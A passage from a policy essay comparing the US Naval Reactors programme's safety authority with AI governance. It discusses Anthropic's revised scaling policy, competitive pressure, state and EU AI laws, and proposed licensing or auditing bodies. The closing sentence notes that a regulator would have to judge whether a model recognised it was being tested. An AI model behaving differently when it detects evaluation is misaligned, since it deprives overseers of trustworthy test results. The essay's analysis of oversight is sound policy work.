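NR's contractors competed to do its work to its standards, and none of them could win by putting a less cautious reactor to sea first. In 1998 Bechtel won the contract to run the Bettis laboratory, and GAO rejected a protest from a Westinghouse company that had also bid. Fluor replaced Bechtel at both NR laboratories in 2018. The new Navy contract still paid costs plus a fixed fee, according to Exchange Monitor's *Nuclear Security & Deterrence Monitor Vol. 22 No. 28*, and the contracts were meant to provide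 ten years of stability.

AI developers can get ahead of competitors by accepting weaker protections. Anthropic's safety framework used to commit the company to pausing development if it could not keep the risk from a more capable model acceptably low. The February 2026 version dropped this promise. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, call that version the framework's most significant update so far. Anthropic said it might still delay if it had a significant lead, but that it "will not necessarily delay" if competitors were moving ahead with weaker protections, as quoted in Tech Newsday's *Anthropic drops binding AI safety pledge in revised policy*.

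Anthropic blamed stronger competition and a lack of effective regulation. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive saying it made no sense to make commitments alone "if competitors are blazing ahead". In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, someone at Anthropic who had pushed for the change pointed out that the policy had always allowed for revision if other developers did not make similar commitments, but he accepted that Anthropic was responsible for giving people a different impression. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders who follow the company closely think it broke its word.

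Anthropic's argument is tempting but risky, as an invented example shows. Suppose two developers each have a 1 percent chance of causing a disaster this year, and a third, more careful one has a 0.2 percent chance. If the careful company pauses, the total risk falls only from about 2.2 percent to 2 percent, and its customers move to the others. It may do more good by staying in business. But every company can believe it is the careful one, and if all three reason this way, none of them pauses.

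After dropping the pledge, Anthropic still stopped some tests and training for weeks in the summer of 2026 to repair known faults. The old pledge covered a harder case, in which the company would have had to hold back a more capable model for as long as it took to make it safe.

NR worked under military urgency too, with a Navy deadline for *Nautilus*, so urgency alone does not rule out careful engineering.

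Having a single state customer does not guarantee safety margins, either. The Soviet navy had no commercial rivals, yet it sent *K-27* to sea when its reactor's coolant needed cleaning. A government customer can press an AI company too. Tech Newsday reported that, in the week Anthropic changed its policy, the US defence secretary told its chief executive to relax safeguards on military use or risk losing a $200 million contract. American power companies, by contrast, kept improving after many began to compete for customers, under a regulator that could shut them down. NR kept its margins because someone who understood the reactor could refuse to run it and keep his job.

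### Authority in law

NR's director has that power under Executive Order 12344 and an act of Congress. AI developers operate mostly under promises and reporting duties. The accord they signed at the White House in September 2026 is voluntary, so breaking it would damage a company's reputation but would not be illegal.

California's law on frontier AI has been in force since January 2026. It requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report serious incidents to the state, with penalties of up to $1 million for a violation. New York's law, due to take effect on 1 January 2027, has similar requirements and gives developers 72 hours to report an incident. These laws make a company's published promises enforceable, but the company still decides most of what to promise. A developer that finds its framework hard to follow could therefore write a looser one.

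The European Union goes further. It requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce the risk of large-scale harm. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine them up to 3 percent of their worldwide revenue. It can also require a company to withdraw a model from the European market, but these powers apply mainly after a company has finished a model.

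None of these laws requires a developer to get permission before training a new model, whereas NR's crews cannot start a new reactor without the director's approval.

### Who could play NR's part

The closest match is the government AGI project that Hastings-Woodhouse imagined. Congress would give a board of technical experts the power to approve or refuse the training of each new model and to decide whether existing models could have more access to other systems. A separate team would estimate the chance of a catastrophe at every checkpoint. She argues only that such a project would need these safeguards, not that the government should set one up.

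The project would share a weakness with NR, because the government would both build the system and judge its safety. The temptation to compromise on safety might be stronger, since the main reason to start the project would probably be to get AGI before China. The project would also give whoever controlled the government control of a very powerful technology. Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project's leaders to stay willing to give up the race if they find they cannot build AGI safely.

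A licensing office is a more modest option. Companies could keep building models but would need its permission for the riskiest steps, much as power companies need a licence to run a reactor. Its main problem would be staffing. Bowman thought it important for the government to have much of the technical expertise itself, so that it could be a demanding customer. His section heads averaged more than 25 years in the programme, while frontier AI companies have existed for little more than a decade and pay far more than a government can. Britain's AI Security Institute has still managed to hire capable researchers, but it tests models with the developers' agreement and cannot block a release.

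Independent auditors, like the evaluators now embedded at Anthropic and OpenAI, have some of the expertise, but they depend on the developer for access and cannot make it act on what they find.

An industry body like INPO could spread warnings quickly among AI companies, which, like nuclear power companies, could all suffer from a disaster at one of them. But most American power companies had local monopolies when they founded INPO, so they lost little by showing each other their mistakes. An AI company that opened its training methods to a rival's engineers could lose its lead.

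A licensing office that used embedded auditors as its inspectors would come closest to NR's position without putting the government in charge of building the models. It could refuse a training run, and it would hear about problems from people who saw the work every day. But its head would lack the predictions that NR's director can rely on, and would have to decide from test scores while judging whether the model had recognised that it was being tested.
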